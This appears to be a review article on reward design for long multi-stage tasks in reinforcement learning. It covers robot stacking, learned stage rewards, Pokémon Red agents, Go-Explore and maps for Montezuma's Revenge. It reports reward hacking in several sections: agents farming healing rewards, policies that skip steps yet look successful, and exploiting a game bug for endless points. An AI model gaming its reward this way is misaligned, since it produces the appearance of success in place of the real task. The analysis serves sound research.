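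In simulation, Riedmiller and colleagues used 13 auxiliary rewards. Some were for touching something, touching nothing or moving a brick. The others were for the bricks' relative positions, such as one being above, below, beside or close to the other. None was for grasping. The same rewards also worked when the researchers replaced the top brick with a banana-shaped object, a change that would have required them to retune a shaping reward.

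The stack reward is 1 when the brick touches another object but neither the robot nor the ground. The robot gets no stack reward while it holds the brick in place, so it must let go to complete the task.

With 36 simulated arms learning together, SAC-X learned to stack in about 5,000 episodes per arm even when the scheduler picked policies at random, and sooner when the scheduler learned. DDPG never learned the task. An agent that trained on all the same rewards but always acted on its stacking policy was a fairer comparison. It sometimes learned to stack, but later and less reliably than SAC-X. Carrying out the auxiliary policies therefore helped beyond the information in their rewards.

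The learned scheduler mattered more in a longer task, where the arm had to put two bricks into a box with a lid. Only the version with a learned scheduler put both in.

A real arm learned to lift a brick in about ten hours and then succeeded in all of its roughly 50 test trials. But the researchers had to adapt the rewards to the hardware. The arm had no touch sensors, and to save time they added rewards that varied with distance. They based the lifting reward on the height of the brick's lowest point, so flipping the brick over would not increase the reward.

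This approach still depends on the designer's tests. *What, not how* (2020), which applies SAC-X to an insertion task, explicitly assumes that the program can compute every auxiliary reward in any situation.

### Real robots and six sub-tasks

Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, used SAC-X to train real robots to stack awkwardly shaped objects, some with slanted sides. They took their rewards from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), which combined five stages into a single reward. The robot receives an amount that depends on the highest stage it has currently reached, plus a fixed amount for each lower stage. The last stage explicitly rewards letting go and moving the gripper away from the finished stack.

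Lampe and colleagues split the combined reward into six sub-tasks, each with its own policy: open the gripper, reach and grasp, lift, place, stack, and stack and leave. Stack and leave, the main task, requires the gripper to be at least 10 cm from the centre of the stacked object.

Ten robots collected about 330,000 episodes, and their policy then succeeded 26% of the time. The researchers trained larger networks on the recorded data, tested the resulting policies on the robots for another 70,000 episodes and trained again on all the data. The final policy succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

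Two comparisons suggest that separate policies contributed to this. A network trained on the same recorded data with only the main reward succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 86% for a network of the same size that learned all six sub-tasks. In simulation, agents trained on the single combined reward failed to stack consistently. The combined reward can work, though, since the earlier methods with success rates of up to 82% came from the work that introduced it, which relied heavily on simulation.

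Separate policies keep the robot from getting stuck holding the object. A lifting policy may still learn to hold it forever, but the scheduler takes control away after a fixed time, and the stacking policy earns no reward for holding.

A bad grasp can still happen, but it does less harm than before. The lifting policy has no more incentive than in 2017 to choose a grasp that suits stacking. However, the stacking policy also learns from the situations in which the other policies leave the arm, and it can use any joint movement to correct them. Riedmiller and colleagues' robot learned to adjust blocks that it had placed imprecisely.

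A faulty completion test is still a problem. If the lifting test accepted a flipped brick, the lifting policy would learn to flip bricks. The main policy would not copy this behavior, because flipping earns no stack reward, but it would lose the practice that real lifting provides. If the test for the main task were faulty, the method would not correct it.

The tests also need equipment. In the 2023 study, the policy worked from camera images and from touch and force readings, but a separate system tracked the objects' positions to calculate the rewards.

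### Stage rewards learned from video

Some recent work replaces these hand-written tests with models that estimate a robot's progress from video. *SARM* (2025) presents a stage-aware model of this kind and argues that a single measure of distance to the goal often becomes uninformative or misleading in tasks with several stages.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, have a vision-language model divide 30 expert videos of each task into stages. They then train a smaller model to recognise the current stage and estimate how far the robot has progressed within it. In a task with K stages, numbered from 0, the reward at each step is

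(stage number + progress within the stage) / K

or 1 if the task has succeeded. The designer no longer writes the list of stages, but still supplies the videos and decides which tasks need an extra check for a secure grasp.

Without that check, the model moved on to the next stage before the gripper had secured the object. The arm then often moved to the target without the object or dropped it on the way. Yang and colleagues call this failure stage leakage. It resembles the flipped brick, since in both cases the program counts a grasp that has not happened.

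In the simulated task of picking up a cube, the learned reward led to a success rate of 63%, compared with 96% for a hand-written dense reward and 1% for a sparse one. On two easier tasks, pushing and pulling a cube, the learned and hand-written rewards worked about equally well.

The holding problem could also recur. A robot that pauses halfway through the last of four stages earns 0.875 per step, so under the same assumptions as before, finishing would be worthwhile only if the robot succeeded at least 88% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not report any such pausing.

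In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their reward can favor waiting over finishing the task. The robot receives a learned progress score between 0 and 1 at every step, and success ends the episode without a bonus. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays at a score of 0.5 for 100 steps earns about 32, while one that finishes immediately earns at most 1. In Popov and colleagues' task, a skilled enough arm would earn more by stacking the brick, but here even a perfect robot would earn more by waiting. The robots improved anyway, probably because they started by imitating demonstrations that finish the task.

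Their main concern, however, is that a robot can skip steps and still appear to succeed. Putting an object in a drawer means opening the drawer, placing the object inside and closing it, but simply closing an empty drawer produces an image that looks like success. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, similarly warns that a policy can look well organised while skipping hidden prerequisites or exploiting stage rewards.

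RoboLongR's reward model takes into account earlier events in the episode. The researchers cut successful demonstrations into segments, swapped some of them and trained the model to give a score of zero from the first misplaced segment onwards. The model can therefore also penalise a valid alternative order of steps.

On 18 simulated tasks, the robots succeeded 31.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.8% after imitation alone and 22.6% with the best alternative reward. The success rate for stacking blocks was 27.3%. Without the swapped segments, the overall average fell to 24.3%.

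A second safeguard uses the true outcome of each episode. If a robot fails the same task three times in a row despite scoring above 0.65 each time, the program lowers the scores for all three attempts. This would catch a robot that hovers until time runs out, but it also lowers the scores for any stages the robot completed correctly. Without this correction, the average success rate was 28.4%.

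## Pokémon Red with story milestones as rewards

*Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, takes a new player about 25 hours and has dozens of stages, compared with a few for stacking a brick. The player explores a grid of towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them in turn-based battles. Before the final battles, the player has to beat eight opponents called gym leaders, who each give a badge when defeated.

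In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. They measured progress by seven milestones: reaching Viridian Forest, beating the first gym leader (Brock), reaching a cave called Mt. Moon, reaching Cerulean City, beating the gym leader there (Misty), completing a quest for a character called Bill, and beating a thief. The game keeps no score, so the researchers had to write the entire reward.

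### Four rewards

At each step, the agent presses one of seven buttons. It observes a shrunken greyscale image of the screen, a small map of the squares it has visited, its Pokémon's health and levels, and a list of completed story events. The researchers used PPO to train a single policy, with no upper level, on the sum of four rewards.

The event reward is 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle, a conversation or a step in a quest. The navigation reward is 0.005 for each square that the agent visits for the first time in an episode. The healing reward is

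R_heal = 2.5 × Σ (health after − health before) / full health

where the sum runs over the party of up to six Pokémon. The agent receives it whenever health goes up, whether from a potion, a new level or a visit to a Pokémon Center, and pays nothing when health goes down. The level reward depends on L, the sum of the party's levels:

R_lvl = 0.5 × min( L, (L − 22)/4 + 22 )

Each level is worth a reward of 0.5 until the total reaches 22, and 0.125 after that. The researchers chose 22 because they considered it a reasonable level for fighting Misty.

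These numbers set the relative value of very different things. An event is worth as much as 400 new squares. Healing one Pokémon from almost no health to full health earns nearly 2.5, more than the event reward for beating a gym leader.

The completion tests for events took little work because the game's original programmers had, in effect, written them in the 1990s. *RL Algorithm and Policy*, from a later project by some of the same researchers, explains that the game records story events in 320 bytes of memory, with up to one event per bit. The later project still had to add four events that this record leaves out.

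### Designer knowledge outside the reward

Events also determine how long an episode lasts. The agent starts with 10,240 steps and gains 2,048 for each event it completes, so an agent that completes 40 events gets 92,160 steps. The researchers ran 32 copies of the game at once. With a fixed episode length, all the copies would have restarted together, and the agent would have trained on similar parts of the game for long periods and might have forgotten the rest.

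The extra time probably does little as an incentive, because with a discount factor of 0.997, any reward more than 10,000 steps away is worth practically nothing to the agent. The extra time mainly gives agents that make progress more practice in the later parts of the game. The designers' list of events therefore affects the training setup as well as the reward.

The starting point also reflects designer knowledge. Early in the game, the player has to fetch a parcel from the next town and bring it back. Pleines and colleagues started most agents after this errand because it requires backtracking, and a reward for visiting new squares doesn't encourage walking back over old ones. They also gave the agent Squirtle, a water-type Pokémon with an advantage over Brock's rock-types, instead of letting it choose among the game's three starters.

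The agents could complete the errand, though. In one experiment, 79% of them beat Brock after starting at the beginning of the game and choosing their own Pokémon.

### Changing one reward at a time

The researchers trained each version five times and compared the agents with 30 playthroughs by skilled players. The table gives averages for the main versions. Agents started with Squirtle unless otherwise noted.

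| Player | Milestones (of 7) | Reached Cerulean City | Events | Heals | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.00 | 100% | 50 | 23 | 1,997 |
| Agent with all four rewards (baseline) | 4.19 | 85% | 52 | 13 | 4,275 |
| No level reward | 4.60 | 79% | 58 | 12 | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 | 91% | 43 | 1 | 5,637 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.04 | 0% | 16 | 0 | 3,284 |
| No navigation reward | 0.00 | 0% | 13 | 0 | 35 |
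| All four rewards, starting with Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 0% | 30 | 399 | 2,283 |

Without the navigation reward, agents hardly moved from where they started. The game had presumably recorded most of the 13 events in that row before training began.

Multiplying the navigation reward by ten was almost as harmful. A new square was worth 0.05, so 40 of them earned as much as an event, and the agents avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. Only 4% beat Brock. They also visited fewer squares than the baseline agents, because they completed fewer events, which made their episodes shorter, and because they never got past Brock's city to the large areas beyond it.

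Removing the level reward gave the highest average of any version, 4.60 milestones, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. Results varied a lot between runs, and this version's success rates for the individual milestones add up to at most 4.31. Much of the gain came from Bill's quest, which 32% of these agents completed, compared with 11% of baseline agents.

The level reward was more clearly unnecessary. The strongest Pokémon reached about level 27 with or without it, since the agents gained levels from the battles that earned event rewards. The level reward mostly led them to catch more Pokémon, because a new party member adds all its levels at once. The average party had 3.5 members with the reward and 1.6 without it.

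### Farming the healing reward

The agents that started with Bulbasaur found the clearest way to exploit the reward. Most of them reached Mt. Moon, where they fought wild Zubats. Bulbasaur can restore its own health with a move called Leech Seed, and Zubat has a similar move, so their battles could last almost indefinitely. The agents earned a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered health, and another when they went to a Pokémon Center before it fainted. They averaged 399 heals, compared with 13 for the baseline, and never reached Cerulean City.

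Suppose each heal restores a tenth of Bulbasaur's health, which earns 0.25, and the agent gets one every 30 steps. The discounted value of continuing forever is

0.25 × 0.997³⁰ / (1 − 0.997³⁰) ≈ 2.65

This is more than the 2 the agent would get for completing an event immediately. If the next event is 1,000 steps away, its reward is worth only about 0.10.

As with the simulated bicycle, the designers rewarded gains but did not penalize losses. If they had used the party's health as a potential, each loss of health would have brought a penalty about equal to the reward for the next heal. Penalizing losses doesn't necessarily remove every problem, however. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) uses a reward based on net changes in health, plus 100 for winning a battle. Its agents still tend to prolong clearly lost battles with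 healing moves, perhaps because the health rewards are the only ones they can still affect.

Other agents found a simpler version of the exploit: they fought wild Pokémon near their home town and returned to the player's mother to heal. This happened in at least one of the five runs with Charmander, the fire-type starter. It also happened in the runs where agents chose their own starter and in those with a recurrent network, which gives the agent a memory.

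After the healing reward was removed, baseline agents stopped visiting Pokémon Centers almost entirely, and their average fell to 3.94 milestones. When a whole party faints, the game returns the player to the last Center visited, or to the home town if there isn't one. The agents lost their whole party nine or ten times per episode on average, so they had to keep repeating the walk from home. The healing reward had helped partly by teaching agents to set a nearby restart point.

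With Bulbasaur, removing the reward raised the share of agents that reached Cerulean City from zero to 26%. With Charmander, the share rose from 53% to 88%, but none of those agents went on to beat Misty or complete Bill's quest. A reward that is harmful with one starting Pokémon can be useful with another, so its effect is hard to judge from a single set of runs.

### Milestones that pay only once

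An agent can't repeatedly get the reward for the same event, because the game permanently records that the event is complete. It also gets the navigation reward only once per square in each episode, though there are thousands of squares. Healing is the only one of the four rewards that an agent can get repeatedly for the same thing. The event rewards still led agents to make some poor choices, for reasons other than repetition.

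One of these was the choice of a starter. When agents could choose, they consistently took Charmander, even though Squirtle is the best of the three against Brock. Charmander was the quickest to reach, while Squirtle took one more step and Bulbasaur two.

One step mattered because the discount factor was 0.997. Taking a starter earns 2 for the event and, at level 5, another 2.5 for its levels. Delaying this 4.5 reward by a step reduces its discounted value by 0.3%, or about 0.0135. Beating Brock also earns 2 but takes more than 3,000 steps, so its discounted value when the agent chooses a starter is at most 2 × 0.997³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00024. Even if choosing Squirtle guaranteed the badge and choosing Charmander made it impossible, the badge reward alone would not justify the extra step.

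A higher discount factor would help in principle. At 0.999, the badge would be worth about 0.10 at the start, and a one-step delay would lose only 0.0045. Pleines and colleagues tried 0.999 and 0.9995 but settled on 0.997. The agent would also have to learn that a choice thousands of steps earlier had caused its success or failure against Brock, but its training data came in stretches of only 2,048 steps.

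Agents also tended to skip Misty. Only 27% of baseline agents beat her, and only 2% of those with Charmander, whose fire attacks are weak against her water-type Pokémon. An agent can reach the next city without her badge, and beating her earns the same reward of 2 as an optional conversation with someone who hands over a potion. But a chart of the story in *The Environment*, also from the later project, shows that the player must beat her before fighting the third gym leader. None of the agents got that far, so none could learn that skipping her would prevent that fight.

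The event reward tracked progress only loosely. Baseline agents completed slightly more events than skilled people did, 52 against 50, but only 4.19 milestones against 7. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because people finished this part of the game in about 17,000 steps and agents could take several times as long, which gave them time for optional battles. Still, the reward is a flawed proxy even without farming, because the agent collects many easy events that each count as much as a difficult, necessary one.

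Pleines and colleagues suggest that critical events may need stronger rewards. The designer would then have to decide which events are critical and how much to increase their rewards, which requires knowing the later parts of the game.

Some failures had little to do with reward size. Bill's quest requires three simple interactions in order, and leaving his house resets the sequence. Among agents playing with faster text and no battle animations, 71% visited the house but only 19% completed the quest. Among agents with a recurrent network, 49% reached Cerulean City and 48% completed the quest, so the agents without one probably failed because they couldn't remember what they had just done.

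### What a hierarchy would change

Pleines and colleagues call hierarchical training promising and mention Director, an agent that learns both to set goals and to reach them. They suggest that choosing a starter Pokémon could be a single high-level action, which would remove the agent's preference for the starter that takes the fewest steps to choose.

Whether it would do so depends on how the upper level discounts rewards. h-DQN discounts once per subgoal, so "take Squirtle" and "take Charmander" would each count as one step. If beating Brock came ten subgoals later, its reward would keep 97% of its value, and the agent could learn that Squirtle was the better choice. But in the standard theory of options, discounting depends on the number of basic steps, so Charmander would keep its small advantage and the badge would remain too far away to matter.

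A hierarchy would not by itself stop the agent from farming heals. If the upper level received the same four rewards, it could alternate between "fight Zubats" and "visit the Center", like the upper level that earned a bonus for the key in the lever room. The designers would have to give the healing reward only to the controller and reward the upper level only for events. The upper level would then send the agent to a Center only when healing helped the agent complete more events.

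That change could leave the upper level with too little to learn from early on, though less so than in Montezuma's Revenge, because Pokémon has many more events before the first major obstacle. An agent exploring by subgoals might also not need the navigation reward, which gives a bonus for every new square, but someone or something would have to supply subgoals that lead out of the home town.

Misty is a harder case because an upper level that looked further ahead could learn to value her badge for the later progress it allows only after some agents had beaten her and gone on to the third gym. Until then, it would have the same reason to skip her that the existing agents have.

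A small tree blocks the way to the third gym. To get past it, the player must obtain a move called Cut, teach it to a suitable Pokémon and use it on the tree. *Field Interactions and Exploration* reports that teaching and using such a move takes at least 17 actions. An agent choosing among seven buttons at random would produce a particular sequence of 17 about once in 230 trillion attempts. If a hierarchical agent had "cut the tree" in its list of subgoals, its upper level could choose that subgoal in one decision, but its controller would still have to find the button presses, and the designer would have to know that trees can be cut. Pleines and colleagues think the agent needs another reward for these behaviours, but warn that each new reward may introduce new exploits.

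### Finishing the whole game

The later project did beat the whole game, still with PPO and a small network but with much more designer knowledge. *The Environment* describes a fixed route through the story and scripts that act for the agent. These scripts provide unlimited money, throw away unneeded items when the bag is full, teach two of the three necessary moves and solve the boulder puzzles. A script also taught Cut at first, but the developers later removed it.

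The project starts with Bulbasaur or Charmander because either can learn the move Cut, unlike Squirtle, which Pleines and colleagues chose for its advantage against Brock. A starting choice that helps with the first milestone can therefore make a later one harder, just as a grasp that lifts a brick can be unsuitable for stacking it.

*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025) gives agents extra rewards for entering certain important areas. In a discussion of the project, a reader objected that the reward "smuggles in" knowledge of the game. A developer replied that without the extra rewards, agents did not spend enough time in a hideout they had to clear and wandered the world collecting other rewards. When wild battles were on, many ended up fighting ghosts in a tower.

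In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, the developers call the rewards for particular areas their least favourite addition, but they see no way to remove them while the agent can't understand the game's text. A person learns where to go next largely by reading what characters say. The developers had winning runs with each script removed individually, but did not yet have a stable run with all of them removed.

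### Hand-written rules against looping

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers three short tasks at the start of the game: leaving the player's house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. In early experiments, agents paced between two squares to collect small rewards for movement, or pressed the A button over and over. Mudireddy and Patibandla responded to reward farming by adding more rules.

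Their final reward includes 1.0 for moving to a new square, 10 for moving to a new map, 20 for entering tall grass and 50 for winning the battle. To discourage looping, they added penalties for visiting a square more than three times, repeating a pattern of buttons and returning to the same small area. The penalty for pressing one button three times in a row is 0.1, with another 0.2 for more than five times. They also gave small bonuses for breaking out of a pattern and for using at least four different actions in a short period. Larger penalties made training collapse, so they had to tune the size of each reward and penalty as well.

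With the rules against looping, the share of episodes that counted as loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. An episode counts as a loop if the agent visits a square more than ten times or repeats button patterns more than 20 times. The penalties target the same behaviour, so training on them should lower the count even if the agent gets no better at the game. A bonus for varied actions could also reward cycling through four useless buttons, although Mudireddy and Patibandla do not report this happening.

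Agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won the battle in about half. It is hard to tell how much the rules helped without success rates for agents trained without them. The setup also made the tasks easier. Each task started from its own saved game, the researchers removed the Start and Select buttons, and a person sometimes had to press through dialogue during testing.

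### Language models and their tools

Language models have finished Pokémon games without any of these rewards, but people disagree about how much their tools and maps contributed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its model, describes an independent developer's project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a close counterpart of Red. The model finished in 813 hours while the developer, Joel Zhang, was still changing the setup, and in 406.5 hours with the final version. Zhang's program supplied text from the game's memory and a labelled map of explored squares, and the model could call on other copies of itself to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. It played about as well without the screen images, so it evidently relied on the text. The model's own ability also mattered, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simpler paths. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025),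 Zhang asks readers not to treat the project as a benchmark, and argues that the map is not cheating because people naturally build mental maps as they play. Anthropic reported in 2026 that earlier Claude models had struggled with Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, even with helpful tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a run in which the same model reached the first badge in 1,785 turns with only screenshots and its own notes. According to the logs, however, it wrote down where to go for the parcel, and whom to talk to, 141 turns before receiving it. The model had already learned much of the story in training, so it still had outside knowledge without the maps and tools.

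## Deep Abstract Q-Networks and Go-Explore with hand-made maps

A designer can also describe the space without naming subgoals. For example, a rough map of Montezuma's Revenge can record which room Joe is in, where he is in the room and which keys he holds. The program can then treat any neighbouring entry on the map as something to reach, so nobody has to list "the second ladder" as a subgoal. Deep Abstract Q-Networks and Go-Explore both use such maps. Go-Explore also reports results without the map, which allow a fairly direct estimate of how much the map helps.

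### A map of rooms, keys and doors

In *Deep Abstract Q-Networks*, Roderick, Grimm and Tellex gave their agent a map with 12 attributes: Joe's location, whether each of four keys is present, the state of each of six doors, and the number of keys Joe holds. A location consists of a room and one of nine equal sectors in a three-by-three grid over the screen.

The map has to include the keys because the right move often depends on them. Lintunen and Machado explain that a player can finish the first level only by collecting at least three of its four keys and saving two of them until the third-to-last room. The shortest such route passes through 15 rooms.

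A planner at the upper level uses only the map, which starts empty. Once Joe has reached an entry, the agent explores from there without a goal up to 100 times. Each time Joe crosses into another entry, the program adds that crossing to the planner's list of actions. The planner is R-Max, an older algorithm that assigns a high reward to every action until the agent has tried it a set number of times, here 100. Its plans therefore lead towards the least-tried parts of the map.

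The lower level consists of DQN-style policies that take only the screen as input. The policy for a crossing receives a reward of 1 if Joe arrives in the intended entry and 0 otherwise. An attempt ends when Joe reaches any other entry, or after 500 steps. As in h-DQN, only the upper level receives the task reward.

With 24 rooms, nine sectors, four keys and six doors, the map has 24 × 9 × 2¹⁰ possible entries, or about 221,000. To avoid learning a separate policy for each, the program describes a crossing by the attributes it changes, so walking from one sector to the next is the same action whatever Joe is holding. The designers also wrote yes-or-no tests, such as "near a locked door with a key", to mark the places where keys and doors matter.

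Roderick and colleagues say that making the map takes little engineering, because the designer specifies the states but not the routes between them. They still call the need for a hand-made map their method's main drawback. One difficulty is that where the agent can go from a map entry should not depend on how it got there. Suppose an impassable wall divides room A, with a door to room B on one side and a door to room C on the other. If the map has a single entry for A, the planner will treat the route from B to C through A as possible. The designer has to know about the wall and split the entry in two.

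The plain grid worked well enough in Montezuma's Revenge, but the researchers had to block sector changes while Joe was falling so that the agent would not enter a new sector and then die there.

### Going back with the key

Roderick and colleagues first tested the agent on a toy version of the game, also with 24 rooms, where the only reward was a 1 for reaching the last room. The agent had to find a key to leave the first room, collect two more keys from different rooms and then open the last two doors. It learned to do this consistently. A version of DQN and an agent given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states never scored above zero, either on this map or in a simpler four-room world. The toy map took more work than the grid because the researchers drew its sectors by hand and made them smaller on narrow paths where one wrong step was fatal.

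In the real game, the agent with the map found six of the 24 rooms in 50 million frames, while the agent with the bonus found 15. When the game ended after one death, the agent with the map still found six rooms, but the other two agents never left the first.

The bonus is smaller when the screen looks more familiar. The program that estimates familiarity treats Joe's position and the presence of the key as independent, so the walk back from the key looks familiar and earns less than staying nearby. With spare lives, the agent can avoid the walk by dying on purpose. On the map, each sector becomes a new entry once Joe has the key, so going back takes him to entries the planner hasn't explored.

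The one-life comparison is weaker than it looks because Roderick and colleagues ran their agent only once and had to write their own version of the agent with the bonus. In the ordinary game, that version found only seven to ten rooms instead of 15.

### Why the map misses timing

The six rooms are the only ones Joe can reach without passing a timed trap, such as a bridge that disappears and reappears over lava. The map has no attribute for the bridge, so one entry covers both when Joe can cross and when crossing is fatal, and the planner can't represent a plan to wait.

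The lower-level policy could in principle learn to wait, because it sees the bridge on the screen. But it gets no reward until Joe has crossed by chance, and random play never got him across. The agent stops exploring from that entry after 100 explorations of at most 500 steps each, so it can stop before reaching the rest of the level if Joe doesn't cross within those 50,000 steps or fewer. Roderick and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for unfamiliar states at the lower level. A designer could also add the bridge to the map, but would first have to learn that it matters.

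### Go-Explore's loop

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) use a map to remember places rather than to plan routes. They give two reasons why agents that earn a bonus for novelty get stuck. An agent may leave a promising area half explored and never return, because it has already used up the bonuses on the way there. Even if it tries to return, its random actions may throw it off course.

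Go-Explore keeps an archive of cells, each of which groups together similar states of the game. The archive starts with one cell, the start of the game, and grows by repeating four steps:

1. The program picks a cell, favouring those it has rarely visited or that have recently led to new ones.
2. It restores the game to the state saved for that cell.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
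4. It saves each new cell with its game state, its score and the path that led there. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old path.

This shortens the search for the key much as a reward at each ladder would, but it requires no subgoal reward or neural network.

The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game responds identically each time. A final training phase, called robustification, turns it into a policy. This phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward method, with Go-Explore's paths as the demonstrations. During training, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the network chose, so the network can't rely on a memorised sequence. The final network takes only the screen as input.

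### Image cells and hand-made cells

Ecoffet and colleagues compared two kinds of cell. An image cell is the screen in greyscale, shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness. A hand-made cell combines the level, the room, Joe's position on a grid of 16-pixel squares, and the rooms where he found the keys he is holding.

Hand-written code reads these features from the screen. It finds Joe by searching for pixels with a red value of 228, and it detects a room change when Joe's position suddenly shifts from one edge of the screen to the other.

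The map also affects which cell the program picks. With hand-made cells, the program favours a cell if the square next to it is missing from the archive, or if the program has never reached the same place with more keys. It also favours the highest level reached so far. Image cells have no obvious neighbours, so comparing them with hand-made cells tests these selection rules as well as the cells themselves.

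The table gives the 2019 results for the exploration phase alone.

| | Image cells | Hand-made cells |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 50 |
| Average number of rooms found, over all levels | 35 | 238 |
| Levels solved | Level 1 in 57% of runs, level 2 in one run | 9.1 on average |
| Average frames to solve level 1 | 640 million | 57.6 million |
| Average score | 57,439 | 148,220 |

The map cut the frames needed to solve the first level by a factor of about 11. The actual reduction was larger, because the average for image cells leaves out the 43 runs that had not solved the level after 1.2 billion frames.

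Hand-made cells also reduced the time Go-Explore spent exploiting a bug, because runs that used them favoured cells in later levels. After a certain sequence of actions, Joe can stay forever in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Of the 57 image-cell runs that solved the first level, 51 had a best path that exploited this bug, which is reward farming with the game's own score instead of a designer's bonus.

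Ecoffet and colleagues removed the bug from the image-cell demonstrations by discarding every path that had not reached the highest level in its archive. This version therefore also used a little knowledge of the game, between exploration and the final training.

The map mattered even more in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game, where many of the 255 rooms look almost identical. In 2019, Go-Explore with image cells found 22 rooms and no reward. With hand-made cells, which record the room number, it found all 255 rooms and paths worth 70,264 points on average.

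### Scores after the final training

After the final training phase in 2019, the networks averaged 43,763 points with demonstrations from image cells and 666,474 with demonstrations from hand-made cells.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) reported new runs in which the program set the size of its image cells automatically and used a finer position grid for hand-made cells. Exploration with image cells averaged 24,758 points, lower than in 2019, but the 2021 figure counts only scores at the end of an episode. After the final training, the averages were 43,791 with image cells and 1,731,645 with hand-made cells.

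The map multiplied the final score by about 15 in the first version and 40 in the second. These ratios make the map look more valuable than it was, because every level after the third is nearly identical to the third. In 2019, the demonstrations from hand-made cells ended when Joe completed level 3, but the trained networks solved 49.7 levels on average, and many had not died when they reached the time limit. Without the limit, one network solved 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million points. The number of rooms found and the number of frames used are better measures of the map's contribution.

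In 2019, the final training took about 4.4 billion frames with image cells and 4.6 billion with hand-made cells. The map made exploration more efficient but did not shorten this phase, although the networks trained on hand-made cells had to learn three levels instead of one or two.

### Is a map cheap knowledge?

Ecoffet and colleagues defend the map as "easy-to-provide domain knowledge" and regard the ability to use such knowledge as an advantage. They point out that their 2019 score was more than nine times that of Salimans and Chen's agent, which learned from a recorded human game, arguably a much stronger form of help. Although the map contains no route or list of places worth visiting, it encodes the knowledge that keys, rooms and levels matter and that most other things on the screen don't.

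Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, objected to how Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before the paper came out. The headline score of 2 million points depended on "a lot of domain-specific knowledge", while the version with image cells scored about 35,000. Irpan considered this a mild presentation problem, since 35,000 was still about three times the previous best.

He objected mainly to Go-Explore restoring saved states, or replaying stored actions in a game without randomness. He compared this to a person choosing helpful starting states, which can matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. He also criticised the comparison with earlier agents, which had faced randomly repeated actions while Go-Explore had not. The 2019 paper corrected this by adding randomly repeated actions to the final training and testing.

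The 2021 paper responds to criticism of restoring states by introducing a version of Go-Explore that must play its way back to a cell. A network follows the stored path and receives a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches along the way and 3 for the last, so the cells serve as subgoals that nobody had to list. This version averaged 97,728 points, but the researchers tested it only with hand-made cells. They showed that Go-Explore could work without the hand-made map or without restoring states, but not that it could work without both.

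A robot experiment in the same paper suggests that a map alone is not enough. A simulated arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and was rewarded only for success. The hand-made cells recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, for shelves with doors, the positions of the door and latch. Go-Explore found successful paths for every shelf within 20 million frames. An agent that used the same cells but earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones found no successful path in a billion frames.

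Researchers still use Go-Explore's map. *TopoExplore* (2026), which tests a new exploration signal, reads the level, room, keys and position from the memory of Montezuma's Revenge and builds its cells from them. It also detects doors by looking for a particular colour, set by hand from the game's graphics.

People bring similar knowledge to a game they have never played. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing the graphics of a simple platform game to hide different kinds of visual information, including what the objects were. Removing some of this information increased the time people took to finish from about 2 minutes to more than 20. General expectations mattered most, such as that objects are important and that the game is visually consistent.

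This supports part of Ecoffet and colleagues' defence. Human players of Montezuma's Revenge also rely on knowing what keys and doors are for, so an agent that starts without this knowledge faces a harder problem than they do. But people can use the same knowledge in almost any game, whereas somebody had to write code specifically for this game to find Joe and count the levels.

### Where Montezuma's Revenge stands now

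*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the best recent result without a map. Its program, GowU, runs many copies of the game at once. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for 3 to 20 steps. Copies that lose a life restart from the surviving copy with the highest score, and if several are tied, from the one whose screen a neural network rates as least familiar. This familiarity measure replaces Go-Explore's cells, and exploration failed without it.

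GowU's exploration averaged 98,249 points after 400 million frames per run. After a final training phase like Go-Explore's, the policies averaged 196,312, and the worst of ten training runs averaged 130,501. The overall average is more than four times Go-Explore's 43,791 with image cells, but far below its 1.7 million with the map. Unlike Go-Explore, GowU faced randomly repeated actions during exploration as well.

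GowU still relies on some hand-made help. It needs to restore saved states, and Mhammedi and Cohan chose to count a lost life as a failure. They also added a rule for this game alone to stop the program from exploiting a newly discovered bug.

Agents that can't restore states score much lower. Mhammedi and Cohan list scores of 8,152 for random network distillation, 9,429 for MEME and about 14,500 for BYOL-Hindsight, all of which explore by seeking novelty or surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods of this type fail to score at all in the game. Its method, which rewards the agent for improving its predictions, made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

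Wayfarer scores lower still, at about 5,000, but it has no map, learns from a single running game and receives no signal when it loses a life. Ecoffet and colleagues report that a human expert averages 34,900, more than twice the best of these scores.

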